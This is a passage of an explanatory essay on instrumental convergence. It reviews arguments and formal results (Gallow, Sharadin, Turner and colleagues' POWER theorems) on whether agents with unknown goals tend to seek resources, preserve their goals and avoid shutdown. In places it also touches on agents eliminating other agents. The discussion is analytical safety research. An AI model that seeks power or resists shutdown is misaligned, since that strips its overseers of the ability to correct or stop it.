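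Broad descriptions of a means pass this test more easily than narrow ones. The only kind of alternative to "acquire resources" is managing without more resources. The alternatives to "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" also include using drills or explosives and buying the ore from someone else. Suppose an observer thinks that an agent's best source of energy is sunlight with probability 0.4, uranium with probability 0.3, coal with probability 0.2 and something nobody has thought of with probability 0.08. The remaining 0.02 is the probability that the agent is better off without more energy. If the agent judges correctly, "it will get energy" has a probability of 0.98, while no forecast that names the source has a probability above 0.4. The broad forecast is safer partly because it covers the sources nobody has thought of.

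Arbital's explorers could likewise forecast only that the builders will carry energy efficiently. Superconductors may not be the best way to do that at the limit of technology, but the forecast doesn't depend on which way is best.

We can refute a claim that agents will converge on a strategy by finding a single better one. Suppose someone proposes that an agent that wants paperclips will trade with people and respect their property. Trade would produce more paperclips than doing nothing, but if we can see that the agent would get vastly more by ignoring property rights, we should give a low probability to its respecting them, at least until somebody describes a law-abiding plan that does better still. We don't have to believe the agent will follow the particular plan we used as a counterexample.

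People are bad at thinking of such rivals when the rivals are strange or unpleasant. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* discusses a proposal to give an AI system the goal of producing smiles. The proposal's supporters imagine the system making people happy, which would produce some smiles, but regular doses of heroin would produce more, and so would turning all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces. An observer who considers only means that a decent person might use will overestimate *r* for each of those means.

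The best means also varies with the situation. A chess program usually protects its pawns, but it will give one up when that is the surest way to checkmate. Someone who had watched a few games might wrongly conclude that it has a rule about protecting pawns. Likewise, an agent that collects metal to make paperclips wouldn't normally tear down a working paperclip factory for the metal in it.

### What it is to promote a goal

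The philosopher Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the comparison with rivals undermines the most alarming version of Bostrom's thesis, that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. An agent has such a reason only if acquiring them would *promote* its goal. The natural account is that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Sharadin tests three baselines on the example of an academic called Artie.

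- **Doing nothing.** Artie has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it unless he pesters the department. Doing nothing is the way to get the job, but it can't be more likely to succeed than doing nothing, so on this account it doesn't promote his goal.
- **Not doing the act.** Artie will now get the job if he writes to either the chair or the dean, but not if he writes to the president. If he doesn't write to the chair he will write to the dean. Writing to the chair therefore makes no difference to his chances and doesn't count as promoting his goal, even though it guarantees success.
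- **The moment before.** Artie has the job and wants tenure. He will publish regularly with probability 0.88, sporadically with probability 0.1 and never with probability 0.02, and his chances of tenure would be 0.95, 0.75 and 0.001 respectively. Before he decides, his overall chance is about 0.91. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 0.75, so on this account it works against his goal, although it is far better than not publishing.

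Sharadin's remedy comes from an earlier paper with Finnur Dellsén, *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*. They hold that an act promotes a goal only in contrast with some other act. For example, publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal of getting tenure when compared with never publishing, but not when compared with publishing regularly.

The claim about resources therefore also needs a contrast. Almost any agent would do better by acquiring extreme amounts than by acquiring none, but this is alarming only if the agent has no other options. Sharadin compares it to the claim that, almost whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, which is true but gives nobody a reason to avoid Brett. Sharadin rejects the much more alarming claim that almost any agent would do better with extreme amounts than with moderate ones. Someone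 who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with a dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class would do worse with the million.

Sharadin also considers the view that an act promotes a goal by making the world more like what the agent wants. If the goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, counting one more grain brings the world closer to it, while acquiring a fortune doesn't. This view is little help to a forecaster, because it implies that buying a plane ticket doesn't promote being in San Francisco, yet travellers buy tickets anyway. Sharadin grants that defenders of the view usually combine it with an account based on probability.

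The contrastive account is the right one for forecasting. It is another form of the ticket test, because the observer has to ask which available act the agent would rank highest. But it doesn't imply that agents will be moderate. If a dollar and a million dollars are equally good for buying gum, the goal gives the agent no reason to seek or avoid the million, and the agent's choice will depend on what it takes to get each one. Bostrom would also question whether they are exactly equal. He suggests that even an agent that wants only 32 paperclips could use more resources to check repeatedly that it has 32.

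Sharadin has two replies about goals with no natural stopping point, such as calculating the digits of pi. The first is that nobody has shown that most goals are of this kind, so the question is again which prior to use. The second is that having extreme resources differs from pursuing them. Sharadin would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, because the pursuit is difficult and can fail in ways that a more modest one can't. This is a fair point about people, but how much it matters for another agent depends on how easily that agent could succeed.

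### A lower bound on success

An observer who can't work out which means is best may still be able to predict how well a capable agent will do. Arbital supposes that a superintelligence facing no opposition could make 10<sup>55</sup> paperclips by spreading as far as possible and converting all the matter it reached. If it wants paperclips, we should expect it to make at least that many whatever plan it chooses, because it would choose a different plan only if it expected to make more.

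The argument requires the agent to be *instrumentally efficient* relative to the observer, a term from Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. This means that the agent's strategy always achieves at least as much, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of. For this to hold, the observer only needs to be less clever than the agent.

For example, suppose a farmer can see that a canal would bring 1,000 litres of water a day to a dry field. If an engineer is efficient relative to the farmer and wants as much water as possible on that field, the farmer should expect the engineer to deliver at least 1,000 litres a day. But the engineer might drill a well instead, and a shopkeeper who had stocked spades for the canal would then sell none of them.

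The bound is only as reliable as the observer's belief that the known strategy would work. If the canal would have silted up within a week, the farmer had no reason to expect 1,000 litres. The bound also applies to only one goal at a time. An observer who doesn't know whether the engineer wants water, corn or timber can work out a minimum for each, but these minimums share nothing the observer could use to predict what the engineer will build.

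There is no matching upper bound. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares an observer who doesn't know all the rules to an 11th-century person looking at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. That person might not recognise it as a way to cool a hot room, and couldn't safely say how cool the room might get.

### Vingean uncertainty

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about an intelligence far greater than a human's. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The term *Vingean uncertainty* comes from this difficulty. As an agent's abilities grow beyond an observer's, the observer becomes less able to predict its exact moves but more confident that it will achieve its goals.

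Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves that well, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it would succeed.

Your confidence about who will win doesn't come from your probabilities for the individual moves. Suppose you write down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Your expectations about the next move from any position are the same for both programs. Yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. You can hold both views because you can't calculate where all those moves would lead.

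A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner.

The same reasoning applies to means. Suppose the observer who is 70% sure that *R* is best sees an agent with *a* = 0.95 pass it over. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that *R* is best falls to 0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95), or about 0.11. If the agent judged correctly only 60% of the time, it would fall only to about 0.61. In this example, when a capable agent ignores a means that the observer thought was probably best, the observer was probably wrong.

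Greater ability sometimes makes an agent's moves easier to predict. Arbital notes that two very strong chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem in the same way if a human could solve it too, because weak engines make idiosyncratic mistakes. In noughts and crosses, an ordinary person can learn perfect play, so no opponent can surprise them with a better move. Greater ability brings the agent's choice closer to the best one, which helps an observer who knows what the best one is. Arbital therefore argues that we can predict the choice between "gather more resources later" and "never gather any more resources", even for an agent whose methods of gathering them we couldn't imagine. Bostrom similarly thinks we can predict that a superintelligence will pursue the convergent means, but not the specific actions it will take, which might exploit physics that nobody has discovered.

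### One mistake in many forecasts

Arbital's 90% test covers many utility functions, but it relies on the same beliefs for all of them, since it applies "given our beliefs" about which policies lead to which outcomes. If those beliefs are wrong about *R*, they may be wrong for every end on the list.

Suppose ten agents have different ends, and *R* is the best means either for all ten ends or for none. The observer is again 70% sure that it is best. Each agent seeks *R* with probability 0.95 if it is best and 0.05 if it isn't, and the agents make their mistakes independently. The forecast for any one agent is 0.68. The ten agents' choices are correlated because they all depend on whether *R* is best, so treating them like ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 68% of the time gives very different results.

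| Number of agents that seek *R* | Shared doubt about *R* | Ten independent forecasts of 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| At least six | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| None | 0.18 | 0.00001 |

Most of the agents will almost certainly seek *R* if it is best, and almost certainly won't otherwise, so the chance that most seek *R* is about 0.7, the observer's original confidence that *R* is best. With a hundred agents the chance would still be 0.7, but treating the forecasts as independent would put it above 99.9%. Treating them as independent would also put the chance that none of ten agents seeks *R* at about one in 89,000, when the real chance is nearly one in five.

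So the number of different ends that seem to call for a means is weaker evidence that an agent will seek it than it looks. Someone who argues that *R* would make each of a hundred goals easier to achieve has made a case for convergence given one picture of how the world works, but the hundred arguments together test that picture only once. Broad descriptions also help here, because a prediction that the agent will seek "energy" could still be right even if the observer was wrong about uranium.

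The agents may share mistakes too. Kings who all read the same books on alchemy would all waste money on it, and AI systems that learned from the same text might share false beliefs about what works. In the extreme case, where all ten agents always reach the same verdict on *R*, the chance that all of them seek it is 0.68 and the chance that none does is 0.32.

An observer in this position would learn more by investigating *R* than by adding more ends to the list. One way is to watch what a well-informed agent does. In the earlier case where the agents' mistakes are independent, the forecast for the second of the ten agents starts at 0.68. It rises to about 0.93 if the first agent seeks *R* and falls to about 0.15 if the first passes *R* over, even though the two agents want entirely different things.

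## Deciding whether to predict a plan, a first step or a kind of act

Suppose a courier has to deliver a parcel to one of ten houses, and an observer thinks each house is equally likely. Nine of the houses are across a bridge, and four have stairs up to the front door. The observer should give a probability of 1/10 to a delivery at any particular house, 9/10 to the courier crossing the bridge and 4/10 to the courier climbing stairs. All three probabilities come from the same beliefs, but they differ because a delivery to one house is a complete *plan*, crossing the bridge is a *first step* that nine plans share, and climbing stairs is a *kind of act* that four plans include.

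Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) makes the strongest case that an observer can predict very little about an agent with unknown ends. Gallow uses the ignorance prior described earlier, in which the agent's utilities for different worlds are independent and as likely to be a given amount above average as below it. He says that an agent choosing among *n* acts has a bias towards a particular act if its chance of choosing that act is more than 1/*n*. A bias in this sense can be tiny. If you ask people to pick a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

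### Small worlds and grand worlds

The results depend on how much detail each world includes. In a *small-world* decision, at least one world can result from more than one act, so the description of that world leaves out which act the agent chose. In a *grand-world* decision, each possible world can result from only one act, so the agent can care about the act itself as well as its consequences.

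Gallow gives an example in which, for each possible world, the agent has an act that is certain to bring it about. The agent also has an uncertain act that might bring about any of the worlds. If these are small worlds, the uncertain act can't be better than every certain one, because it offers an average of the outcomes when the agent could have the best of them. An observer can therefore rule it out for any agent that isn't indifferent between all the worlds. If they are grand worlds, the agent might choose the uncertain act because it enjoys not knowing what will happen. For any act in a grand-world decision, some desires would make it the best one.

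Gallow thinks real agents face grand-world decisions. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi would have to stop calculating for a while to seize more resources. A model that leaves out how the agent spends its time assumes the agent wouldn't mind the interruption.

### Choosing a single act

Gallow proves that if two acts have different expected consequences, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. This holds even if one act is winning a fortune and the other is losing a finger. The reason is that any desires that favour act A over act B can be reversed, so that each world valued some amount above average is now valued the same amount below it. The reversed desires favour B, and the prior makes them as probable as the originals.

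An agent chooses an act only if it likes that act at least as much as each alternative. So no act in a one-off decision can have a probability above 1/2 of being chosen, however useful it looks to the observer.

With three or more acts, the probabilities needn't be equal. Gallow shows this by assuming that the observer draws the utility of each world from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let *σ*² be the variance of that distribution, a measure of how widely the utilities are spread, and let *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*) be the probability that act A leads to world *W*. From the observer's point of view, the variance of the act's expected utility is

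$$\operatorname{Var}(EU_A)=\sigma^2\sum_W P_A(W)^2$$

The sum of squared probabilities is the chance that two independent tries of the act would have the same result. It is higher when the act leaves less to chance. It is 1 for an act whose result is certain, 1/2 for a fair coin toss between two worlds, and 1/4 for an even draw among four.

An act that leaves a lot to chance mixes good results with bad ones, so its expected utility is usually close to average. An act with a certain result is more likely to be either very good or very bad for the agent. An average act is at no disadvantage when there is only one alternative, but it is rarely the best of several.

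| Act | Sum of squared probabilities | Chance that the agent likes it best |
|---|---|---|
| One certain result | 1 | 38% |
| Coin toss between two results | 1/2 | 33% |
| Even draw among four results | 1/4 | 29% |

Gallow gives the same percentages in his illustration of the effect. The certain act is also the most likely to come last, again with a probability of 38%.

In a grand-world decision among *n* acts, the agent chooses any given act with probability at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. The act has to beat *n* − 1 rivals, and it has an even chance against each. Beating one never makes it less likely to beat the others, since it suggests that the agent likes the act a lot. An act gets close to this minimum when it leaves so much to chance that its expected utility is almost average, because it then comes first only if all its rivals are below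 average.

The means on Bostrom's list don't obviously leave less to chance than the alternatives. Gallow points out that an agent can't easily predict what it will do after improving its own mind. If the agent is new and disruptive, its survival might make the future less predictable than its destruction would.

An observer must decide what counts as a separate world before calculating the sum of squares. An act that is sure to produce a ton of coal has a sum of 1 if the observer counts "a ton of coal" as one world, and nearly 0 if each possible arrangement of the lumps counts as a separate world. The same problem came up with the machine with the lamp.

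### Choosing a sequence of acts

Most of the means on Bostrom's list are useful because of what they let the agent do later, so an observer also has to consider sequences of choices. A *contingency plan* specifies what the agent will do in every situation it might reach. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should use one. A *resolute* agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even if it would later do better by changing course. A *sophisticated* agent works out what it would choose at the last stage, then uses that to decide what to do at the stage before, and so on back to the present.

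Gallow illustrates the difference with an agent that wants only paperclips. Yesterday a predictor who is never wrong studied the agent's program, and gave the agent 100 paperclips if the program showed that it would hand one back at the end. The agent doesn't know whether it got them. It can now give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction; otherwise, the predictor tells it. At the end, the agent decides whether to hand over the one paperclip.

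Suppose the agent follows *evidential decision theory*, so it chooses whichever act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. If it doesn't know the prediction, it would be glad to learn that it hands over the paperclip, because that would mean it had received the 100. Once it knows the prediction, handing over a paperclip only leaves it with one fewer. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would refuse then, so it expects to end up with nothing if it learns the prediction. It gives up the 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, hands over one more and finishes with 9. A resolute agent keeps the 90, hands over the one paperclip as planned and finishes with 99. An agent that could bind its future self to the plan would also finish with 99.

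A resolute agent makes only one choice, between whole plans, so Gallow's results about single acts apply to its plans. The agent is as likely to prefer one plan to another as the reverse, and a forecaster can't give any plan a probability above 1/2 of being chosen.

But a first step can have a much higher probability than that. Gallow imagines somebody offering an agent a different prize each day. The agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are ten prizes, the agent loses nothing by waiting, and it has to take the tenth if it gets that far. There are ten plans, each certain to lead to a different prize, so each is the best with probability 1/10. Nine of them begin with waiting, so a resolute agent waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

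A sophisticated agent gets the same result by different reasoning. It knows it will later take the best of the remaining prizes, so it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. The first prize has an even chance of beating any one of them, but only a 1/10 chance of beating them all.

By the same reasoning, many agents have grounds to keep their desires. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent will soon choose between A and B, but can first let its desires change so that it will definitely choose A. If it cares only about whether it gets A or B, it never has a reason to change. Half the time it prefers B and has to keep its desires to get it. Otherwise it prefers A and will get it either way. If it tosses a coin in that case, it keeps its desires with probability 3/4 overall. In the grand-world version, it might also care whether its desires change, so it has three possible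 outcomes: A with its old desires, B with its old desires, and A with the new ones. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

One exception is an agent Gallow describes that wants only to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing the left button makes it want to push the right one instead, so it can't push the left button even once without giving up its goal. Pushing the right button reverses the change.

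Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's result doesn't depend on such a requirement. It assumes only that the agent judges both options by the desires it has when it chooses, and that new desires would sometimes lead it to choose something it now likes less.

### The objection about first steps

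A commenter on an open draft of Gallow's paper objected that even odds between plans don't count against instrumental convergence. The commenter imagined a world described by a thousand numbers and an agent with a million turns. The agent can use a turn either to change one of the numbers by 0.01 or to improve its technology, after which each change will be 0.1.

One plan is to make a particular series of a million small changes. Another is to improve technology first and then make a particular series of 999,999 larger changes. The commenter accepted that a random agent is equally likely to prefer either plan. But almost all the plans that are best for some agent could still begin by improving technology, which is what people mean by instrumental convergence. The commenter suggested calling a first step convergent if an agent with *n* possible first steps takes it with probability above 1/*n*.

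Tarsney later defined convergence in a similar way, using the positions an agent can move into with its next action and how likely a random agent is to choose one over another.

The commenter was right about the logic, as Gallow's own prize example shows. The agent is as likely to prefer taking the first prize to taking the seventh as the reverse, yet it waits on the first day 9 times out of 10.

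Gallow replied that he had no idea what would happen in the commenter's world, because two biases have opposite effects there. If a step opens up more choices, more plans begin with it, so the best plan is more likely to be one of them. But those plans may also leave more to chance, which makes each one less likely to be the best.

Either bias can outweigh the other. Suppose a farmer can stay at home and grow wheat or barley, with results she knows exactly, or go to sea and sail to one of three islands. If she also knew exactly what she would find on each island, three of five equally likely plans would begin with going to sea, so the probability that she goes to sea would be 3/5. Suppose instead that each voyage could turn out in thousands of equally likely ways. If her utilities for these outcomes are independent, the good and bad ones nearly cancel out, and every voyage has an expected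 utility close to average. She then goes to sea only if she thinks both crops are worse than average. This has a probability of 1/4, so staying at home is the more likely first step, even though most of the plans still begin with going to sea.

The commenter answered by removing both biases from the example, so that nothing happened by chance and the agent had as many actions available after improving its technology as it would have had otherwise. The commenter still expected most agents to improve their technology, though this would depend a little on the distribution over desires.

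In this version, whether improving technology is a more likely first step than the others depends entirely on the prior. Under Gallow's prior, it would be no more likely than any other, because every first step would begin the same number of plans, each plan would lead for certain to its own world, and each world would be equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The commenter proposed a different prior, a *Gaussian process*, which can give similar worlds similar utilities.

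A traveller can walk to one of four benches in the village park, or fetch a bicycle and ride to one of four towns. If her utilities for the eight destinations are independent, she fetches the bicycle with probability 1/2. If she thinks one bench is as good as another, there are effectively five destinations, and she fetches it with probability 4/5. Walking and cycling each give her four options, and she has no uncertainty about any of them. The bicycle is useful because it takes her to places that differ in ways she cares about.

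Other commenters thought Gallow's independence condition unrealistic for the same reason, since worlds that share features should have related utilities. They have a good point, because an agent's liking for one park bench is usually evidence of how it feels about another. But similarity doesn't always favour greater ability. If the four towns were indistinguishable and the walks led to a library, a bakery, a church and a pub, the traveller would go on foot with probability 4/5.

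Gallow has shown that if we don't know an agent's desires, we have no reason to expect one complete plan over another, except that plans that leave less to chance are slightly more likely. The same isn't true of first steps, as his example of the prizes shows. The commenter has shown that we can be nearly certain how an agent will begin even when its possible plans are equally likely. But the commenter gives no calculation to support the claim that nearly all agents in the million-turn world would improve their technology, only that it seems clear.

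Gallow's published conclusion is only that, for most of the means on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which a random agent is no more likely to pursue them than not. That could be true even if agents pursued those means in nearly all the decisions they actually faced. Gallow doesn't assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face, because he knows of no natural way to do so. Tarsney describes Gallow's and Thorstad's arguments as "primarily negative", meaning that Gallow and Thorstad find a lack of support for convergence on power but don't claim to disprove it.

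### From a first step to a kind of act

An observer who correctly predicts an agent's first step can still be wrong about what kind of thing it is trying to do. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game and keeps it alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose it can play up to nine times and is equally likely to adopt any of the ten possible plans. It then plays in the first round with probability 9/10, because only one plan takes the safe option immediately. Averaged over the ten plans, its chance of surviving the game is about 50%.

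This agent favours a step that might give it more choices, even though the step might also leave it with none. Someone who noticed that agents tend to keep their options open, and concluded that they tend to protect their lives, would have made a bad forecast.

Giving every plan the same probability exaggerates the effect, because playing leaves more to chance. If we instead draw the utility of each possible ending independently from the same normal distribution, an agent that maximises expected utility takes the safe option at once about a quarter of the time, rather than a tenth. But independent draws assume that the agent might feel quite differently about dying in the second round and dying in the third. If it cares only about whether it lives or dies, and is equally likely to prefer either, it takes the safe option half the time, so most of its apparent preference for playing came from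 counting the endings separately.

Similarly, a tendency to keep one's desires is different from a tendency to stay alive. An agent can want things to happen after it dies. In the discussion of the draft, Gallow explained that his result is only about whether an agent changes its desires, and an agent that dies hasn't changed them, even though it hasn't retained them.

One reader of the draft asked whether Gallow's results implied that agents who prefer to leave less to chance might want to get rid of other agents, who make the world harder to predict. Gallow replied that even if a world without people were more predictable, a plan to eliminate them would depend on how they responded, and so might leave more to chance than sparing them would. A future without people might also offer fewer choices, since other agents are always presenting us with decisions. Another commenter objected that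 many agents behave predictably, and are no different from any other physical system that might be hard to control. The first reader agreed, but thought that having fewer agents would still make the world easier to control.

Neither side can settle this by thinking about random desires. The answer depends on what would happen if an agent tried, which is part of the model of means. Thorstad uses Gallow's point to question Turner and colleagues' conjecture that agents will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. Even an agent that strongly prefers to keep its options open might have more options with other agents around.

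A forecast of a kind of act can also predict less than the name for that act suggests. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then every agent has a use for power by definition. Gallow remarks that birthday candles are useful in the same sense if an agent gives up nothing to have them, yet nobody expects superintelligent machines to carry them. Power in this sense would also look different for an agent that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to grow roses, so an observer who didn't know the agent's ends wouldn't know what to look for. Tarsney avoids this difficulty by defining power in terms of the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, whether or not it wants any of them.

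## Calculating how often keeping options open is best

The machine with three jobs stayed on with probability 3/4 because three of its four outcomes required staying on. That calculation ignored how long the machine would take to reach an outcome and whether what happened on the way would suit its goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) accounts for both by using a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of an agent that makes one choice after another.

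At each step the agent is in some *state* and chooses an *action*. The *transition* probabilities determine which state comes next, and depend only on the present state and the action. Each state has a *reward*, a number for how much the agent values spending a step there. The *discount rate* γ is between 0 and 1. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ<sup>*t*</sup> of its full value, so a higher γ means a more patient agent. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 8 that is three steps away is worth 1 now. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, and an *optimal* policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

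If we know an agent's environment but not its goal, we know the states, actions and transitions, which make up the model of means, but have only a prior over the rewards. Turner and colleagues ask what an optimal policy is likely to do under such a prior.

Their main example is the environment with two rooms and a shutdown state that Thorstad later modified to create Dreamland. Once the agent has entered a room or shut down, it can never come back. Each room has an entrance and two spots beyond it. In the right room, the agent can stay at either spot indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay at only one of the spots, and whenever it moves to the other, it has to move back on the next step.

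### The probability that an action is optimal

Turner and colleagues define an action's *optimality probability* as the probability, under the observer's prior over rewards, that some optimal policy takes it. If the agent always acts optimally and ties have probability zero, this equals the observer's probability that the agent will take that action.

We can calculate how often keeping options open is best in the two-room example by drawing each state's reward independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A completely impatient agent, with γ close to 0, cares only about the next state. That will be one of the two entrances or the shutdown state, and each has a 1/3 chance of having the highest reward.

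A very patient agent, with γ close to 1, cares about its long-run average reward. Shutting down gives it one reward forever. The right room gives it the better of two rewards. The left room gives it either the reward of the one spot where it can stay or, if it moves back and forth, the average of the two spots' rewards. The right room is best with probability 0.47, the left room with probability 0.29 and shutting down with probability 0.24.

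So the same agent avoids shutdown about 67% of the time if it is impatient and 76% of the time if it is patient. An observer who doesn't know γ has to average over it, as with any other unknown fact about what the agent wants.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have. They write it in capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary word. If *V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy can expect from state *s* when the rewards are *R*, then

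$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the agent's choices can't change it. The fraction in front turns the discounted total into an average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

At the shutdown state, the agent receives the same reward forever. That reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so it averages 1/2, and the agent's POWER there is 1/2. From either spot in the right room, the agent can settle at whichever spot has the higher reward. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so the agent's POWER at either spot is 2/3.

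The calculation for the left room takes one more step. Let *a* be the reward of the spot where the agent can stay, and *b* the reward of the other spot. Starting from the first spot, the agent does best to stay if *a* is larger, which gives it an average of *a*. If *b* is larger, it should move back and forth, collecting *b*, *a*, *b*, *a* and so on, for a discounted average of (*b* + γ*a*)/(1 + γ). In both cases the result equals (max(*a*, *b*) + γ*a*)/(1 + γ). The larger of *a* and *b* averages 2/3 and *a* alone averages 1/2, so POWER is

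$$\frac{\tfrac23+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}}{1+\gamma}$$

This is about 0.61 when γ = 0.5 and approaches 0.58 as γ approaches 1, because a patient agent loses more by having to spend every other step at the worse spot.

| First move | Chance of being best, γ near 0 | Chance of being best, γ near 1 | POWER there, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right room | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Left room | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
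| Shutting down | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

In a world without chance, an older measure called *empowerment* equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. Someone has to choose the number of steps, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which the answer keeps changing as that number alternates between odd and even. POWER avoids this problem by using the agent's own discount rate.

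But POWER also depends on the prior. If the observer is certain that the agent wants only to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Tarsney similarly concludes that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without information about its final goals.

POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. As Turner and colleagues point out, some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In another of their examples, an agent can go left, where it can easily reach either of two final states, or right, where it can reach any of three, but two of those three each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards and a patient agent, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that hasn't discovered the two special actions can expect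 only 1/2 on the right, so it would do better on the left. A forecaster who used POWER to predict where such an agent would go would wrongly choose the right. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about.

### What "most" means

The uniform prior made these calculations easy, but Turner and colleagues wanted results that didn't depend on it, so they looked at what happens when we rearrange which states get which rewards.

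*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left and be eaten by a ghost, or go right and eventually reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values being eaten at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0. These three values can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Being eaten has the highest value in two of them, and one of the fruits does in the other four. Most of the assignments therefore favour staying alive, even though the original agent wants to be eaten.

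The general definition compares each set of rewards, or each prior over rewards, only with its own rearrangements. Turner and colleagues say that one action is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with another, if at least as many rearrangements favor it as favor the other for every such set or prior. A tie is enough, so "most" here does not require a majority.

At least as many sets of rewards make the right room better as make the left room better. If a set makes the left room better, swapping the two rooms' rewards, entrance for entrance and spot for spot, makes the right room better. After the swap, the agent can do on the right anything it could do on the left before, for the same rewards, and it can do no better on the left than it could on the right before. Different sets of rewards stay different after the swap, so each set that favors the left room has its own matching set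 that favors the right. Some sets that favor the right room have no such match, because the right room has a second spot where the agent can stay and the left room doesn't.

This proof works for every value of γ, but it requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one that differs only in the names of the states. It doesn't apply to the farmer who could stay at home or sail to islands she knew nothing about, because renaming states can't turn a guaranteed crop of wheat into a voyage with thousands of possible results. So the proof is consistent with Gallow's finding that such a farmer would probably stay at home.

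The theorem is most useful to a forecaster when the prior is symmetric, meaning that rearranging the rewards leaves it unchanged. Every rearranged version is then the same prior, so the right room's optimality probability under it must be at least as high as the left room's. This holds for independent uniform rewards, and also if the observer expects an agent that wants only one state or dreads only one state. If the prior isn't symmetric, the theorem's result holds for most rearranged versions of it, but not necessarily for the prior itself.

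### Ending up somewhere other than shutdown

Few real environments contain exact copies of this kind, so Turner and colleagues also prove a theorem for agents that maximize only their average reward in the long run (γ = 1). This average depends only on the pattern of states the agent keeps visiting. If one group of these patterns contains a renamed copy of another group, and the two groups share no states with each other or with the remaining patterns, the agent tends to end up in the larger group.

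It follows that if there are at least two states where the agent could stay forever, then for each of them, most reward functions favour ending up elsewhere. If there are at least three such states, the reward functions are not always evenly split between that state and the alternatives.

Agents may still pass through states where they could stop. The theorem implies that a robot crossing a room will tend not to stand still in the middle forever, but it may well pass through the middle. Shutdown is different because it is a *terminal state*, which the agent can never leave, so an agent that is going to end up elsewhere can't enter it. In Pac-Man, going towards the ghost leads to one final screen, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns available, so escaping is better under most reward functions.

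The theorem guarantees only that shutdown isn't best for more goals than keeping options open is. The stronger 76% figure for the two rooms came from an explicit prior. Turner and colleagues also leave open whether the result about optimal actions holds for agents that are slightly less than perfectly patient. They do prove this for POWER, which changes smoothly as γ approaches 1.

### When more POWER is a detour

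An optimal agent doesn't always tend to move to where it has more POWER. Turner and colleagues give a small environment as a counterexample. Going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4, and going north-east leads to a state with POWER 2/3. But with independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, north is optimal with probability only 1/3, and north-east with probability 2/3.

A camper can face the same odds when choosing whether to pitch her tent for the season on a hilltop, by a lake or in a wood. One path goes over the hilltop and down to a junction, where it divides for the lake and the wood. Another goes straight to the junction. Suppose the value she places on each site is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On the hilltop she can still choose any of the three sites, and the best of them has an average value of 3/4. At the junction she can choose between two, and the better one averages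 2/3. But if she prefers the lake or the wood, going over the hilltop only delays her, so she takes that path only if the hilltop is her favourite, which has a probability of 1/3.

POWER measures how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over its possible goals. Predicting the agent's first step, however, requires knowing how often that step is the best one. A step that opens up more options doesn't help an agent that already knows which option it wants and has a quicker way to get there. This can happen only when the two paths lead to some of the same places. When the agent must choose irreversibly between two branches and one contains a copy of the other, the larger branch tends to have more POWER and to be the better choice for a patient agent.

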